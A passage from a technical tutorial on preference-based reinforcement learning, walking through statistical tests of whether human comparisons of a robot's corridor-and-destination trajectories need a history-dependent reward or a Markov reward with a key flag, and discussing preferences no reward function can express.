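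In the first dataset, the linear program returned a certificate with two comparisons. People preferred the door to the charger after the north corridor and the reverse after the plain corridor.

#### Fresh labels

The tester decides in advance to continue only if at least 37 of 60 new people give the expected answer to each question, then asks all 60 both questions. This rule has a false-alarm rate of at most 4.6%, even if noise varies between questions. Of the 60 people, 45 prefer the door after the north corridor and 42 prefer the charger after the plain corridor, so the conflict recurs.

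If the counts had been 45 and 33, the tester should have stopped and kept the Markov reward, because the first result could have been an artefact of the search for certificates. This rule would still detect a strong conflict about 88% of the time if 70% of people truly held each preference and their answers were independent.

#### Cycles and pooling

The same 60 people also answer the other two questions of the swap quadruple. When the robot ends at the door, 48 prefer the north corridor to the plain one. When it ends at the charger, 38 prefer the plain corridor.

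If each trajectory has a utility, the log-odds around the loop of four comparisons should cancel, as in the utility test. The log-odds for the two questions about where to go total 1.10 + 0.85 = 1.95, and those for the two about corridors total 1.39 + 0.55 = 1.94, so there is no sign of a cycle.

To check for pooling, the tester looks at each person's answers to the original two questions. Both answers match the certificate for 34 people, exactly one matches for 19, and neither matches for 7. If people merely have different Markov rewards, then by the earlier person-by-person test, the 41 people with two matches or none should split about evenly between those two groups. The probability that 34 or more of them would have two matches is then about 0.00001.

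If either check comes out differently, there are good reasons not to adopt a history-dependent reward. It can't fit a cycle in the comparisons, and it would only hide other causes, such as differences between people or changes in their standards during the study. If two groups have different tastes, a separate Markov reward for each would describe them better.

#### Additions to the state

Adding a "key collected" flag to the state can explain this conflict, but adding a clock can't, since the corridors are equally long. With the flag in the state, however, the walk to the door with a key no longer visits the same states as the walk without one. A Markov reward can then fit any answers to the four questions, so a good fit is not evidence that the flag is the right addition.

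The tester needs a comparison that could show the reward with the flag is wrong, such as one using the south corridor. The robot has a key after either the north or the south corridor, so if that reward is right, people's preference between the door and the charger should be the same after both.

The flag isn't enough. Of 60 people, 45 chose the door after the north corridor, but only 30 chose it after the south corridor. If the flag were enough and everyone had the same symmetric choice rule, "door after north" and "charger after south" should together get about half of the 120 answers. They get 75 (p = 0.004). The flag accounts for the original reversal, but a smaller conflict remains, and the tester can't find any other relevant difference between the corridors.

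If 43 people had chosen the door after the south corridor, the total would have been 62 (p = 0.39), and the tester could have stopped after adding the flag. Stopping there will often be best, because the flag at most doubles the number of states and standard reinforcement learning algorithms still work. But a tester who keeps adding variables will eventually be able to fit any ranking, because the state will contain the whole history. The tester should therefore check each addition against new comparisons that it could fail to fit.

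#### Held-out comparisons

The tester now trains four reward models on 2,000 comparisons from 80 people and tests them on 500 comparisons from another 20 people. Two of the models are transformers of the same size, trained the same way. Both receive the position, the action and the key flag, but one also receives the earlier steps. Lower losses are better, and predicting 50% for every comparison gives a loss of 0.693.

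| Reward model | Average loss on held-out labels | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.655 | 51.9% |
| Position and key flag | 0.590 | 55.4% |
| Transformer, earlier steps hidden | 0.588 | 55.5% |
| Transformer, earlier steps visible | 0.579 | 56.0% |

Comparing only the top and bottom rows would greatly exaggerate the value of history. Of the total improvement of 0.076, the flag accounts for 0.065, the change of architecture for 0.002, and seeing earlier steps for only 0.009. Resampling people gives a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.017 for this last gain, so history seems to help slightly.

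The tester can also run a control suggested by the scripted labels in Kim, Park and colleagues' experiments, by generating artificial labels from the fitted Markov reward with the flag and retraining both transformers on them. If the transformer that sees earlier steps still predicts better, its advantage on the real labels is not evidence that people's judgments depend on history.

If the interval had included zero, the tester would have had a reason to stop, because even if the conflict were real, this much data wouldn't be enough to learn a more accurate reward from it. The tester should also report the losses separately for comparisons between the door and the charger, since an average over all pairs can mask a large gain on a few.

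#### The chosen policy

Better predictions matter only if they lead to better behaviour. Suppose people are evenly split between the north and south corridors when the charger follows. The answers then give approximate utilities for all six trajectories in log-odds, setting the plain corridor followed by the charger to zero. The last two columns show the Markov reward returns that best fit these utilities by least squares.

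| Corridor and destination | History-dependent utility | Markov return with key flag | Markov return from position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, door | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| North, charger | −0.55 | −0.28 | −0.04 |
| South, door | −0.55 | −0.28 | −0.51 |
| South, charger | −0.55 | −0.82 | −0.59 |
| Plain, door | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.38 |
| Plain, charger | 0 | 0 | −0.46 |

When every corridor is open, the north corridor and the door are the best choice under all three models. When the north corridor is closed, an agent trained on position alone takes the plain corridor and goes to the locked door without a key. About 70% of people would prefer that it go to the charger. The key flag corrects this behavior, so it is worth including.

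The full history-dependent reward does not improve the agent's choices any further, because an agent trained with the flag already chooses a trajectory with the highest available utility, whichever corridors are closed. The flag model's utilities are off by about 0.27 for each of four trajectories. The bound, which is twice the largest error, allows a loss of up to 0.55, but the actual loss is zero. The tester should therefore keep the Markov reward with the flag, even though a conflict remains and the transformer predicts slightly better.

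*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) gives a condition for how much the agent needs to remember. Under mild assumptions about the preferences, a policy that uses only certain features of the history can be optimal if and only if, whenever possible histories of the same length share those features, at least one action is best after all of them. Position alone fails this condition at the junction, because the door is best after the north corridor and the charger is best after the plain one. Position and the flag together satisfy it, because with a key the door is best after the north corridor and ties with the charger after the south one. The agent can therefore act optimally with less memory than an exact model of people's preferences requires.

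Besides needing fewer comparisons, a simple Markov reward can be easy to inspect. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) shows how to learn a decision-tree reward from comparisons. Each branch tests whether one variable exceeds a threshold, and each leaf gives the same reward to every state-action pair that reaches it. A developer can read the tree and spot a mistake, such as a high reward for standing beside the door without a key. The key flag would be another variable in the tree.

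The decision to keep the Markov reward applies only to this environment. Suppose the charger becomes less useful, so that taking the plain corridor to it has a utility of −0.4 instead of 0. With the north corridor closed, the agent trained with the flag then takes the south corridor to the door, for a return of −0.28 but a utility of −0.55. The history-dependent reward leads to the charger, which is better by 0.15. This is a weak case for using the history-dependent reward, because only about 54% of people would prefer its choice. The tester should repeat this step before using the reward in a new environment.

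### Preferences that no reward expresses

The most expressive model in these five steps is still a reward function. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that an agent can have an optimal policy even when no reward function, including a history-dependent one, can express the preferences. They consider preferences over gambles on trajectories and assume a finite number of observations, actions and steps.

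A reward requires all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but completeness, transitivity and a weaker form of independence, called *consistency*, are enough for an optimal policy. Consistency means that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each with the same gamble C in the same proportions leaves the B mixture at least as good as the A mixture. Continuity isn't needed. Under these conditions, a policy is optimal if, after every possible history, no change to a single action would improve it. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that an optimal policy may not exist without consistency.

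One of their examples is a tie-breaking rule, in which a second criterion matters only when two gambles are equal on the first. Suppose a factory manager wants a robot to minimize the probability of injuring anyone, and compares policies by parcels delivered only when they are equally safe. A reward might subtract M for an injury and add 1 for each parcel. But however large M is, a policy that delivers one more parcel and raises the probability of injury by 1/(2M) increases the expected reward by 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, even though the manager would reject it.

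This limitation may not matter in a single environment. With finitely many observations, actions and steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies. A large enough M makes the smallest difference in safety between them outweigh any possible number of parcels, so maximizing the reward gives the right policy. The same M may fail in another environment where the probabilities are closer together.

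The tester can't detect such a rule from the labels either. A large enough penalty fits any finite set of answers the manager could give under the rule, including answers about gambles, so a failed linear program is never evidence of the rule. The tester would have to learn the rule directly from the manager. The agent could then follow it without a combined reward, by comparing actions on safety first and on parcels only when safety is equal.
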